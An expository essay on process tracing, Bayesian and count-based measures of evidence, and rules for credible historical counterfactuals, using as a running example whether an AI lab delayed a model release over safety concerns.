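Process tracing still involves some comparison, because its tests combine facts about one case with generalisations from other cases. Mahoney illustrates this with Skocpol's claim, from her study of revolutions, that peasants in eastern Prussia lacked strong village communities. Skocpol relied on the general idea that such communities need some land and some independence from landlords. The Prussian peasants had tiny plots at most, and their landlords supervised them closely, so the hypothesis that they had strong communities failed the hoop test.

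Mahoney concedes that these generalisations may be "little more than platitudes", but that is an advantage, because a conclusion can be no more certain than its premises. This is also a reason to break an explanation into small steps. "Safety labs release models late" is a doubtful generalisation, while "people can't act on news they have not received" is hardly open to doubt. The historian Clayton Roberts thought historians were right to leave such truisms out because they would clog the story. Bennett and Checkel accept the clogging so that readers can see each assumption and challenge it.

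Some process-tracing tests rely on generalizations that are not truisms and need evidence from other cases. Barrington Moore argued that England would not have become a democracy without the enclosure movement, in which landowners took over land that villagers had farmed in common. He claimed that enclosure was necessary for destroying the traditional peasantry, and that destroying or lacking such a peasantry was necessary for democracy. English history supports the first claim, but Moore based the second on a comparison of England with Germany, Japan, Russia, China and India. If that comparison is wrong, his conclusion is unsupported, however strong the evidence about English villages is.

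An argument about the delayed release can have the same structure. The chief executive's order to wait was necessary for the delay, and the safety concern was necessary for the order. The first link is true only if the lab would have released a finished model promptly had nobody stopped it, and the evidence for that comes from other launches by this lab or its competitors. The evidence for the second link might be minutes and messages.

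Assumptions drawn from competitors bring back the problem of interference. Obvious facts about how offices work are much less vulnerable to it, because one company's strategy does not change the fact that people can't act on a report before reading it. Process tracing is therefore most reliable when its steps are short and its outside assumptions are commonplace.

### When several explanations are true

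Holmes was looking for one killer, but a delay can have several causes, so evidence for one does not always count against another. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with describing three ways rival explanations can be related besides excluding each other. He considers the four tests far more valuable when researchers take these into account.

The delayed release could involve several such relations. A compute shortage and a lawsuit might be unrelated. Safety concern and an unfinished product might reinforce each other, if engineers were taken off fixing ordinary faults to build the safeguard. Or the legal explanation might include the safety explanation, if the lawyers feared lawsuits because of the pathogen results. A legal memo that cites the test report would then support both explanations, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence against the safety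 explanation.

Rohlfing (2014) makes a related criticism of the doubly decisive test, arguing that the standard account confuses predictions that are unique to one hypothesis with predictions that contradict the others. One of his examples is a study of electoral fraud in nineteenth-century Germany. Large landowners might have rigged elections by taking over the local administration or by threatening the people who depended on them. Orders from a landowner who headed the administration would be a sign of the first method only. But the same man could also have threatened his labourers, so proof of one method does not refute the other.

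Rohlfing proposes that researchers ask separately whether two hypotheses could both be true, and count the success of one against the other only if they couldn't. Researchers can often make hypotheses incompatible by wording them more carefully. For example, safety and compute could both be reasons for the delay, but they couldn't both be the last obstacle to clear unless they cleared at the same time. The sign-off form is doubly decisive about which obstacle cleared last, but it can't show that the other departments' worries played no part in the delay.

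The same outcome can also come about by different routes, which political scientists call equifinality. Process tracing handles this better than the method of agreement because the investigator looks for the route that led to this particular delay. But the investigator must first have thought of that route as a possibility. Checkel once traced how persuasive arguments changed officials' minds, and critics replied that the arguments may have succeeded because the wider public debate had already made them respectable. Bennett and Checkel use this case as an example of the problem their advice should prevent.

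Even the safety explanation covers more than one possible reason for a delay. Executives might postpone a release because they fear what the model could do, or because their safety staff threaten to resign. The test report and the order to wait could look the same in both cases. But executives who had no such fear might also have given in to the threat, so whether the lab would have waited without that fear depends on which reason led to the delay.

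### When a real reason makes no difference

Even if safety is proven to have been a reason for the delay, the model might not have come out sooner without it. The delay may have been overdetermined, meaning that several causes were present and each would have been enough to produce it alone. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lab releases the model on the day the last of the four obstacles clears, and that removing one obstacle does not affect the others.

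| | Product ready | Compute ready | Legal risk settled | Safeguard ready | Release without the safety concern | Delay due to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March | 1 July | 1 March | four months |
| Case B | 1 May | 1 March | 1 March | 1 July | 1 May | two months |
| Case C | 1 May | 1 July | 1 March | 1 July | 1 July | none |

The actual release date is 1 July in all three cases. The worried email, the test report and the chief executive's message could be identical in each, and the executives could truthfully say that they waited for the safeguard. Yet the safety concern accounts for the whole delay in case A, half of it in case B and none of it in case C. In case C, removing either the safety obstacle or the compute obstacle alone would not have changed the date, but removing both would have brought the release forward to 1 May.

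So the investigator has to study the other obstacles as closely as the safety concern, and more evidence that the executives were sincere would not help. The dates can also mislead. In case B, the product team may have finished in May because it knew the safeguard would take until July and saw no need to hurry. Without the safety concern, the product might have been ready on 1 March, and the concern would then have caused the whole four-month delay. Messages showing that managers moved engineers to other work after the postponement would support this explanation.

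A harder problem arises when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. Wang discusses Matthew Rellihan's argument that such backup causes are common in social life, because people who find one way to a goal blocked look for another. Suppose that if the safety team had kept quiet, the lawyers would have read the same test results a week later and stopped the release for fear of being sued. The safety team's objection did cause the delay, but the release would have been late without it. Process tracing is good at finding how the objection led to the delay, but the only evidence of the backup cause may be a contingency plan or the lawyers' conduct before earlier launches.

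Alan Jacobs, in a chapter of Bennett and Checkel's book, sets out what a researcher must show before concluding that an idea caused a decision. The decision-makers must have held the idea, it must have shaped their choice, and it must not simply have followed from their material circumstances. The last condition is especially hard to establish because beliefs and interests so often coincide. Conservative districts, for example, elect members of Congress who sincerely hold conservative views and would lose votes if they didn't. Similarly, a board that wants a careful company will hire a chief executive who believes in being careful and who could also lose the job by being careless.

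Jacobs also warns that people in politics have good reason to exaggerate their public-spirited motives. He recommends looking well beyond the moment of decision to how people behaved over longer periods and what information reached them. For the lab, the most useful evidence would show that everything else was ready. For example, servers reserved for the launch might have stood idle from March, or the lab might have booked advertising. It might also have released another model on time that needed the same chips and carried the same legal risk but had no alarming results in the pathogen tests.

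Complaints about a restraint would be better evidence of its effect than declarations of principle. Nina Tannenwald studied why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, and argued that a moral taboo held its leaders back. According to Bennett and Checkel, some of the best evidence is that presidents and their advisers resented the public's revulsion, which suggests they would otherwise have felt freer to use the weapons. A sales director who complains in private that the pathogen safeguard has cost the company a quarter's revenue is likewise describing what the lab would have done without it.

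Another sign would be a release date that kept moving with the safety work. Wang draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a cause usually affects how and when something happens as well as whether it happens. If a thrown rock breaks a bottle, an earlier throw would have broken it earlier. If a retest of the safeguard and the release both slipped by two weeks, and the release then moved earlier again after an early success, the safety work probably determined the release date, because a data centre that happened to open on 1 July would not produce that pattern.

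Even then, the executives may have feared a scandal more than a catastrophe. The best evidence would be a delay over a danger that outsiders could never have traced back to the lab, since a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to wait.

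## How much should one document change a conclusion?

A chief executive's order to hold a release is stronger evidence than a researcher's worried email, but the labels "smoking gun" and "straw in the wind" don't specify how much stronger. They also don't settle what to conclude when three weak documents favour one explanation and one fairly strong document favours another. Bayesian process tracing is an attempt to answer such questions with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis.

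Let H be the hypothesis that safety concern delayed a release, R the rival hypothesis that a shortage of chips did, and E a document. According to Bayes' rule,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given the document, and P(E | H) is the probability of the document if H is true. The same equation holds for R. Dividing the equation for H by the one for R removes P(E), which is convenient because nobody knows how probable the document was overall:

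P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)]

The last term is the prior odds, the odds an investigator would have given before seeing the document. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the document under H divided by its probability under R. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds.

Suppose the chief executive's order is 20 times as probable if safety caused the delay as if something else did. An investigator who began with even odds now favours safety by 20 to 1, or about 95%. Another who gives the document the same weight but began at 10 to 1 against safety now favours it by only 2 to 1, or about 67%.

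A likelihood ratio compares two particular hypotheses. The order is strong evidence against a chip shortage. But an executive who feared a scandal might have been as likely to send it as one who feared a catastrophe, so the ratio between those two explanations is close to 1.

### The four tests as likelihood ratios

Finding a document multiplies the odds of H by P(E | H) / P(E | R). Searching for it without finding it multiplies them by (1 − P(E | H)) / (1 − P(E | R)). The table applies both formulas to invented probabilities.

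| Test | Probability of the evidence if H is true | Probability if R is true | Finding it multiplies the odds of H by | Not finding it multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 |

No result in the table completely eliminates or confirms a hypothesis. That would take a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and nobody can be that certain about office records. For example, a test report dated after the postponement is evidence against the safety explanation but doesn't rule it out, because someone may have phoned the executives with the result beforehand.

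The ratios also explain Mahoney's point that a hoop test is stronger when few cases could pass it. If the probability of passing under R falls from 0.50 to 0.10, passing multiplies the odds by almost 10 instead of 2.

When documents are independent under each hypothesis, researchers multiply their likelihood ratios to get the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio of all the evidence together. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) reworks Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, replacing its process-tracing tests with Bayesian analysis.

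In a 2022 book, Fairfield and Charman express the strength of evidence in decibels, the unit for loudness, using the formula d = 10 log₁₀(likelihood ratio). A ratio of 1 is 0 decibels and every tenfold increase adds 10, so a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels. A ratio of 5 is about 7. Investigators can then add decibels instead of multiplying odds by likelihood ratios. In the example of the sceptical investigator, prior odds of 10 to 1 against safety are −10 decibels and the order adds 13, which leaves 3 decibels in favour, or 2 to 1.

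Ordinary supporting evidence might be worth 3 to 7 decibels. Fairfield and Charman give 30 decibels to a clue from "Silver Blaze", the Holmes story that Collier used. Some sheep near the stable had gone lame, and Holmes realised that Straker had used them to practise the injury he planned to inflict on the horse. Thirty decibels means that the lame sheep are 1,000 times as probable if Straker had such a plan as if he did not. A careful reader might have said 100 or 10,000, and nothing in the story shows which number is right.

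### Where the probabilities come from

Evidence from other cases can sometimes supply the missing numbers. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs combine it with evidence from inside a case in a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which things may affect which. Their *Causal models for qualitative and mixed methods inference* uses the example of a model in which inequality can lead to democracy by getting people to mobilise. Under that model, if an unequal country became democratic without any mobilisation, inequality didn't cause the change.

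The diagram doesn't show whether inequality encourages or discourages mobilisation, so researchers give each possibility a probability and revise it as data come in. The data may be a few facts about many countries or many facts about one. Humphreys and Jacobs's *Mixing methods* treats both as information about points in the same diagram, which makes the distinction between within-case and cross-case evidence hard to maintain.

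The book *Integrated Inferences* (2023) describes how data can establish how much a clue should change a conclusion. Suppose researchers had records of several hundred product launches, and alarming test reports came before punctual launches as often as before late ones. They would learn that such reports seldom cause delays, so finding one before a particular delay would be weak evidence that it caused the delay. But for frontier AI, those records would have to come from about half a dozen companies that influence one another, so most estimates of how much a clue should count would still depend on the investigator's judgment.

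Sherry Zaks thought this dependence on judgment was dangerous. In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), she concluded that Bayesian process tracing, as it stood, introduced more bias than it corrected in many respects. Supporters had said that the method helps scholars engage fully with rival explanations and protects them from confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They had also said that the order in which researchers examine evidence makes no difference. Multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result, but a researcher who reads a damning memo first may judge the next ten documents less generously.

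Part of the dispute was whether hypotheses have to exclude one another. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that hypotheses about causes exclude one another even when the causes overlap. If Adam and Bertrand are suspects in a murder, "Adam alone", "Bertrand alone" and "Adam and Bertrand together" are three separate hypotheses, and only one can be true.

Zaks answered by working through such a murder. A witness had seen Adam's car near the scene. Receipts placed Bertrand at a distant restaurant half an hour before someone found the body. Bertrand had also left a voicemail asking the victim to bring papers to an office near the scene. Zaks gave the three hypotheses equal prior probabilities, chose likelihoods that seemed fairly conservative, and got a 92% probability that Bertrand had lured the victim to Adam. Yet no evidence connected the two men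 to each other, or either of them directly to the killing.

Most of that result comes from two choices. Zaks judged the voicemail 12 times as probable in a conspiracy as in a killing by Adam alone, and the other two clues don't distinguish between those hypotheses. Zaks also treated a conspiracy as no less likely at the outset than a lone killer. If its prior probability were one-tenth as high, the conspiracy would lead by only 1.2 to 1. The example therefore shows how easily reasonable-looking inputs produce a confident answer, more than it shows a fault in Bayes' rule. Some inputs are also hard to choose. For example, the probability of Bertrand's receipts if he is guilty depends on whether he was cunning enough to lend someone his credit card.

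### Twelve observations and two very different answers

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) shows how much two careful readers' conclusions can differ. In its example, a researcher wants to know why democracy broke down in an imaginary country. The working hypothesis is that elites helped an authoritarian leader into power to keep the left out. The rival hypothesis is that weak institutions failed to stop him. Of twelve observations from interviews, newspapers and archives, nine favour the working hypothesis and three favour the rival. One of the nine is a secret memo that sets out the elites' plan.

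The researcher judges that each ordinary observation favours the explanation it supports by 5 to 1, and that the memo favours the elites explanation by 50 to 1. The Bayes factor is then 5⁸ × 50 × (1/5)³ = 156,250. A colleague accepts the same twelve observations but puts the ratio at only 1.5 to 1 for each ordinary one and 2 to 1 for the memo. The colleague's Bayes factor is 1.5⁸ × 2 × (1/1.5)³, or about 15.2. Starting from even odds, the researcher is 99.999% sure that the elites were responsible and the colleague is 94% sure.

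Small disagreements over several ordinary documents can together matter more than a large disagreement over one dramatic document, such as the memo. The researcher's Bayes factor is about 10,000 times the colleague's. Their disagreement over the memo contributes a factor of 25, and their disagreement over ordinary documents contributes a factor of about 410. The three opposing observations cancel three of the others, leaving five, and the researcher gives each of these a Bayes factor more than three times the colleague's.

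### Counting the evidence

The researcher and the colleague do agree that the score is nine to three, so López and colleagues drop the strengths and use the counts.

López and Bowers had already developed a simpler method based on counting, which they adapted from Ronald Fisher's test of his colleague Muriel Bristol. She said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and by most accounts she sorted them correctly. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of doing so. This figure is a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this favourable to her claim if the rival explanation, that she was guessing, is true.

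No one randomises historical evidence as Fisher randomised the cups, so López and Bowers imagine drawing it from an urn. Suppose a researcher has two interviews that favour a theory and nothing against it. To give the rival theory the benefit of the doubt, they assume that the researcher missed three items compatible with it, just enough for a majority in the urn. If the researcher draws two of the five items at random, the chance of getting both favourable interviews is 2/5 × 1/4, or 0.10. More missed items would lower that chance (ten would make it 0.015), so the p-value is at most 0.10 as long as the rival has a majority in the urn.

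A p-value isn't the probability that the rival is true, and it doesn't measure how well the working hypothesis predicts the interviews. The newer method compares the two hypotheses directly. It uses θ, the share of observations favouring the working hypothesis among all those the researcher could have made. θ is above one half if the working hypothesis is true, and one half or less if the rival is true.

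For a given θ, the probability that k of N observations favour the working hypothesis is C(N, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The probability that nine of twelve observations favour it is about 0.24 if θ is 0.7 and about 0.001 if θ is 0.3. Neither hypothesis implies a single value of θ, so López and colleagues average the probability over every θ above one half, weighting each value equally, and get 0.147 for the working hypothesis.

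There are two ways to treat the rival. One is to average over every θ from zero to one half, which gives a probability of 0.0071. Dividing 0.147 by that gives the "uniform-weights" Bayes factor, 20.67. The other is to let a critic choose the θ that suits the rival best, which is exactly one half. The probability is then 0.0537, and the "worst-case" Bayes factor is 2.73.

Both factors also have an exact formula that needs only whole numbers. Let S be the sum of C(N + 1, j) for every j from 0 to k. Then:

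uniform-weights Bayes factor = S / (2ᴺ⁺¹ − S)

worst-case Bayes factor = S / ((N + 1) × C(N, k))

For nine out of twelve, S is 7,814. The uniform-weights factor is 7,814 / (2¹³ − 7,814) = 20.67, and the worst-case factor is 7,814 / (13 × 220) = 2.73. These formulas suit a large pool, where reading twelve documents hardly changes what is left. If the archive held only 20 documents, the same counts would give factors of 163 and 16.8, because only eight documents would remain unread.

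López and colleagues set the rival aside only if the uniform-weights factor is at least 20 and the worst-case factor is above 1. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 20 leaves the rival with a probability of 1/21, just under 5%. If the worst-case factor is above 1, no weighting of the rival's values of θ can make the counts favour the rival.

The threshold of 20 is a convention, and the example only just passes it. A researcher who expects even a true theory to face much contrary evidence would put more weight on values of θ near one half. With one such weighting, the Bayes factor falls to 7.35. Passing both thresholds doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5%. If the pool is evenly split, which the rival hypothesis allows, nine or more of twelve observations will favour the working hypothesis by chance 7.3% of the time.

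So far the secret memo has counted for no more than a newspaper article. A researcher who thinks it deserves more can count it as ten ordinary observations, which changes the score from 9–3 to 18–3. The formulas then give a uniform-weights factor of 2,337 and a worst-case factor of 143.3. If the memo counts as three observations, the uniform-weights factor is 56. Researchers can still disagree about strength, but only for documents that someone singles out. That disagreement doesn't affect the decision in this example, because the unweighted counts already pass both thresholds.

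### How one-sided was the search?

The calculation so far assumes that the researcher was equally likely to find any document in the pool, whichever side it favoured. This is rarely true, because some witnesses refuse interviews, archives lose papers, and researchers follow leads that interest them.

López and colleagues measure bias in the search for documents with a factor, ω. When ω = 2, the researcher is twice as likely to find a given document that favours the working hypothesis as a given document that favours the rival. If θ is the share of documents in the pool that favour the working hypothesis, the chance that the next document found favours it is ωθ / (ωθ + 1 − θ), instead of θ as in an unbiased search. If the pool is evenly split and ω is 2, two-thirds of what the researcher finds will favour the working hypothesis.

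They then raise ω from 1 until one of the thresholds fails. With every observation counted once, this happens at 1.01, so a search only 1% more likely to find favourable documents would overturn the result. With the memo counted as ten observations, the result holds until ω reaches 2.33.

The 1% figure is so small partly because 20.67 was so close to 20. The worst-case factor stays above 1 until ω reaches 1.56, so a slightly biased search would still leave some support for the working hypothesis. But no historian could show that a search was unbiased to within 1%, and a result that requires that precision is too fragile to settle a dispute.

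### Six published studies

López and colleagues tried the method on six process-tracing studies from political science journals. Two AI agents coded the evidence in each article. A charitable coder accepted the author's framing and settled doubtful cases in the author's favour, while a sceptical coder settled them in favour of the rival explanation. An observation counted only if both coders agreed which side it favoured, and the researchers checked the coding by hand.

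| What the study argues | For and against | Uniform-weights factor | Worst-case factor | Bias that overturns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles among editors made Wikipedia reliable | 12–0 | 8,191 | 630 | 5.49 |
| Poor state intelligence led to mass killing in Indonesia | 14–3 | 264 | 21.3 | 1.74 |
| Symbolic politics produced generous refugee laws in Latin America | 11–2 | 154 | 14.9 | 1.70 |
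| Voters, not elites, created a Catholic party in Prussia | 8–2 | 29.6 | 4.00 | 1.14 |
| Impartial states made Scandinavian land reform peaceful | 9–3 | 20.7 | 2.73 | 1.01 |
| Fear of a court ruling led to Norway's welfare reform | 7–4 | 4.16 | 0.83 | fails without bias |
| The Norwegian study with one letter counted as ten | 16–4 | 277 | 20.5 | 1.67 |

Five of the six studies pass without special weights, but only the Wikipedia study would still pass if the search had been twice as likely to find favourable evidence. That much bias is easy to imagine here, because the coders worked from published articles whose authors chose their evidence while arguing for a thesis. Two of the five also pass partly because the coders counted statistical results as observations. Without those results, the Latin American study falls to 15.0 and the Prussian one to 10.1.

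The coders' disagreements are as informative as the Bayes factors. The method set aside 74 of the 149 observations in the six articles as ambiguous. López and colleagues call this cautious, but it also lets the charitable coder veto evidence against the author. In the Wikipedia study, the sceptical coder flagged several observations that might favour the rivals, but the charitable coder agreed on none of them, so the official score was 12–0. If four of them counted against the author, the score would be 12–4 and the uniform-weights factor would fall from 8,191 to about 40. The study would still pass, but by a much smaller margin. Both coders also ran on the same tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, so they may have shared some blind spots.

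The Norwegian study is the closest to a dispute about an AI company's motives. It examines whether officials changed an unlawful benefits policy because they feared a court or because they had come to see that the law required it. In an internal letter, the welfare agency said the reason was to avoid the court, while senior officials publicly described the problem as a misunderstanding of the law. The study fails when observations are simply counted, because the private letter then gets no more weight than a public statement. It passes, with 25.0 and 2.89, if the letter counts as five observations. Most historians would probably give the letter that much weight, since the officials had an obvious reason to prefer the public version.

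### What counting loses

Counting hides the power of a single item to refute an explanation. Suppose nine emails suggest that a lab delayed a model over safety, and one calendar entry proves that the executives chose the new date before anyone had raised a safety concern. The calendar entry should be enough to reject at least that version of the explanation. But a 9–1 count gives a uniform-weights factor of 170 and a worst-case factor of 18.5 in favour of safety. The investigator could give the calendar entry more weight, but would first have to notice its importance, which the count doesn't show.

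The method also assumes that documents are independent, which is seldom true inside a company. López and colleagues recalculated the nine-to-three example with a correlation between every pair of observations. At a correlation of 0.02, the uniform-weights factor falls from 20.67 to 13.78, below the threshold. At 0.30, it is 2.21, and an evenly split pool would produce at least nine favourable observations out of twelve in 29% of cases, compared with 7.3% if the observations were independent.

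It also isn't always clear what counts as one observation. A thread of nine emails could be one document or nine, so a researcher who splits the favourable threads and keeps the others whole can reach almost any score.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that most of the evidence will support the true explanation. People with a motive they would rather hide leave few records of it and many records of a more respectable one. A safety lab's staff write about safety all the time, so most documents about a delay might mention safety even if a chip shortage caused it. In that case, even a complete and unbiased search would favour the wrong explanation. Likelihood ratios handle this better because the investigator must ask how probable those mentions of safety would be if a chip shortage had caused the delay.

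The bias factor is especially useful when an opponent made a company's records public by releasing them in court. If the opponent was twice as likely to release a damaging document as a harmless one, nine damaging documents out of twelve give a uniform-weights factor of only 2.85 and a worst-case factor of 0.67, so they don't establish the damaging account. A document in the same release that helps the company deserves more weight than usual, because the opponent had little reason to include it.

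## What makes a historical counterfactual credible?

Documents can show that executives delayed a model because of a safety test, but they can't record the launch that would have happened without the test. Historians face the same problem whenever they say that one event caused another, so they and political scientists have developed rules for judging which claims about events that never happened are credible.

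The German sociologist Max Weber argued in 1905 that historians can't avoid counterfactual claims. In a passage Levy quotes, he wrote that "in order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones". One of Weber's examples was the battle of Marathon, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army in 490 BC. Historians call it decisive because they believe Greek culture would have developed very differently under Persian rule. Another example was the two shots fired in Berlin in March 1848, just before street fighting began. If the city was so tense that fighting would have started anyway, the shots hardly mattered.

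Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, made a similar argument in statistical terms. A study's degrees of freedom are the number of cases, minus the number of suspected causes, minus one. With one case and one suspected cause, the result is −1, which is too few to support any conclusion. The researcher has to add either real cases that resemble the original or imagined ones in which the suspected cause is absent. To test the claim that Russia's position in the world, and not communism, explains Soviet foreign policy, one researcher might look at other states in similar positions. Another might ask whether a non-communist government in Moscow would have made the same choices. Both rely on counterfactuals, because comparing real cases assumes that one case shows what would have happened in the other. Using a rival firm to judge a safety lab requires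 the same assumption.

Levy notes that saying a cause was sufficient doesn't imply anything about what would have happened without it. "A spark was enough to start the fire" leaves open whether the fire would have started anyway, since lightning might have struck. But when historians say that a cause was necessary, they mean that the outcome would not have occurred without it. Within a single case, they can test that claim only by asking what would have happened without the cause.

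### Changing as little as possible

To judge a counterfactual, most political scientists start from the rules in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 2020), a collection first published in 1996. Levy revised and extended these rules. They apply to the antecedent (the fact that the counterfactual changes), the consequent (the result said to follow), and the path between them.

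Both the imagined change and its supposed result have to be clear. Many people have said that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo in June 1914. Levy points out that "without the assassination" could mean that the assassin, Gavrilo Princip, missed, killed only the archduke's wife, Sophie, or never tried, and Austria-Hungary might have responded differently in each case. "No war" could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and it could refer to that summer or to the next several years. But every added detail makes the imagined events less probable, so Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail.

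Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the antecedent should change as little of the known history as possible. The aim, as in Mill's method of difference, is to isolate a single cause. The rule doesn't limit how far the consequent can depart from the known history, because that is what the historian is trying to find out.

The assassination is a favourite example because it so nearly failed. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, recounts that an accomplice had already missed the couple on their way to the city hall, and that Princip was lamenting the failure. Then the procession took a wrong turn. To let the cars ahead back up, the archduke's car stopped in front of the bar that Princip had just left, and Princip fired twice at point-blank range. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, the archduke would probably have survived. Levy adds that the best counterfactuals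 replace an unlikely event with a more likely one. A failed attempt was more likely that morning than a successful one.

George W. Bush won the 2000 US presidential election by carrying Florida, where he led Al Gore by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A small change in how ballots were punched would have made Gore president without changing the economy, the armed forces or the government of Iraq. A Gore presidency is therefore easy to imagine, but that doesn't help us know whether he would have invaded Iraq. Levy treats the plausibility of the antecedent and the plausibility of its consequences as separate questions, but people often confuse them. A plausible antecedent can make the writer's account of what happened next seem more credible than it should.

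Leaders are good subjects for minimal rewrites of history because an illness, an assassination or a close election can replace them while leaving most of the country unchanged. Chance sometimes provides real cases to compare. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, assuming that luck largely determines whether an attempt succeeds. They found that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of changes in political institutions.

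A country's institutions are much harder to change in this way. For example, anything that could have made the Soviet Union a democracy by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could credit democracy alone with preventing the Cold War. Fearon uses the term "miracle" counterfactuals for counterfactuals whose antecedents could not realistically have come about. They can help work out what a theory implies, but they are poor evidence about why a particular event happened.

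Several small changes that could easily have happened may make a better counterfactual than a single unlikely one. Lebow considers Pascal's remark that Roman history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been less attractive. This requires only one small change, but the change is arbitrary because nothing in the circumstances made a different nose likely.

The diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder doubted that the rule leaves anything worth studying, because a large change alters too much and a small one too little. Levy replies that small events sometimes have very large effects, and that it is also worth learning when they don't. Schroeder instead started from the outcome and asked how much would have had to be different to prevent it. He concluded that avoiding the First World War would have taken too many changes, all of them too difficult. Someone who asks only what would have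 happened if the archduke had survived Sarajevo could miss this, because everything else that made war likely might have remained.

### Which alternatives were really open?

When the antecedent is a decision, there is usually no wrong turn or close vote to reverse, so the historian needs another way to tell which options were realistic. Scholars have proposed several rules. The historian Niall Ferguson admits only alternatives that people considered at the time and put in writing. The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen want options that were available, that the relevant people considered, and that lost narrowly. Schroeder would have historians examine both the alternatives people considered and those they failed to see. The table shows how these rules would treat four options that a government did not choose.

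| What ministers did with the option | Ferguson | Capoccia and Kelemen | Schroeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debated it, kept minutes and narrowly rejected it | admit | admit | admit |
| Narrowly rejected it in talks that left no written record | exclude | admit | admit |
| Discussed it in a memo and firmly rejected it | admit | exclude | admit |
| Overlooked it, although they could have chosen it | exclude | exclude | admit |

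Ferguson's rule lets others check the evidence, but it favours governments that write things down, and people avoid recording their most sensitive discussions. Capoccia and Kelemen's rule is better at identifying near misses, since officials may mention an option in a memo only to dismiss it. Schroeder's rule is the most permissive and the easiest to abuse, because a historian who knows how events turned out can always think of something cleverer the ministers should have done.

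To judge whether a counterfactual is a minimal rewrite of history, Levy asks why ministers did not choose the option. If a message went astray in an office that normally ran smoothly, imagining that it arrived is a minimal rewrite. If ministers ignored the option because they thought it too expensive or feared the voters, imagining that they chose it is not minimal, because the historian would also have to change their budget or their judgment.

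Lebow objects that Ferguson's rule would put counterfactual history "in a straitjacket" by excluding accidents, impulses, illness and bad weather, which are the most believable ways for history to have gone differently. The wrong turn in Sarajevo, for example, was not a choice anyone had weighed in writing. Another of Lebow's examples is the duke of Alba, who commanded the Spanish army against the Dutch rebels and fell ill in 1572. His inexperienced son took over the siege of Haarlem and refused the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the revolt. Ferguson's rule would forbid historians to ask what would have happened if the duke had stayed healthy.

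Ferguson also broke his own rule in a book on the First World War, where he argued that Germany might have avoided the war by building a larger army. He had in mind General Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men. But Lebow points out that the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and that Ferguson himself calls the necessary spending politically impossible. Lebow also asks how Germany's neighbours would have responded. If France and Russia had each added half as many men as Germany, the German generals would have been no better off.

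### Assumptions that can all be true

A counterfactual about Gore needs further assumptions about his advisers, his relations with Congress and much else. Cotenability, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, requires that all these assumptions be consistent with one another and with the antecedent.

The standard example of a failed counterfactual is the economic historian Robert Fogel's study of American railways. To estimate how much railways contributed to economic growth in the nineteenth century, Fogel calculated how the economy would have developed without them. He concluded that it would have grown only slightly more slowly, partly because Americans would have dug more canals and developed the internal combustion engine and the motor car sooner. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would also have been able to build railways, which makes Fogel's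 scenario inconsistent.

Levy mentions that laws, finance or politics might have blocked railways but not other technologies. That would make Fogel's assumptions consistent, but Fogel would have needed to explain what kind of law or financial system could do this and how else it would have affected the economy. The part of the argument that relies on canals is not affected, since canals don't require engines.

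The inconsistency can be harder to see when it concerns a person. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the close election of 1960 and was president during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. John F. Kennedy chose a blockade, but Nixon was more aggressive and might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Lebow notes, however, that a president that aggressive would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in, and so no missile crisis.

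### What can stand in for missing evidence

No documents record what would have happened after the antecedent, so the historian has to predict what people would have done. Levy argues that this prediction must rest on generalisations that have held up elsewhere. Otherwise the writer can invent any outcome. Tetlock and Belkin therefore want the generalisation behind a counterfactual to have real-world consequences that researchers can test. For example, someone who claims that a larger army would have made Germany more peaceful should be able to show that states usually become more peaceful when they enlarge their armies.

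Elster described how only a narrow range of theories can support a counterfactual. The theory has to be weak enough to allow that the antecedent could have happened, but strong enough to predict what would have followed. A theory that implies Gore could never have won the 2000 election can't be used to predict what he would have done as president.

Lebow thinks the social sciences cannot meet criteria of this sort. The psychologist Robyn Dawes would accept a counterfactual only if it rested on well-supported statistical regularities, and Lebow replies that fifty years of research have produced no established laws of international politics. He adds that no theory of politics covers assassinations or missed messages. Epidemiologists assign a virus an arbitrary infection rate to see what would happen, and nobody objects that no theory predicted that rate.

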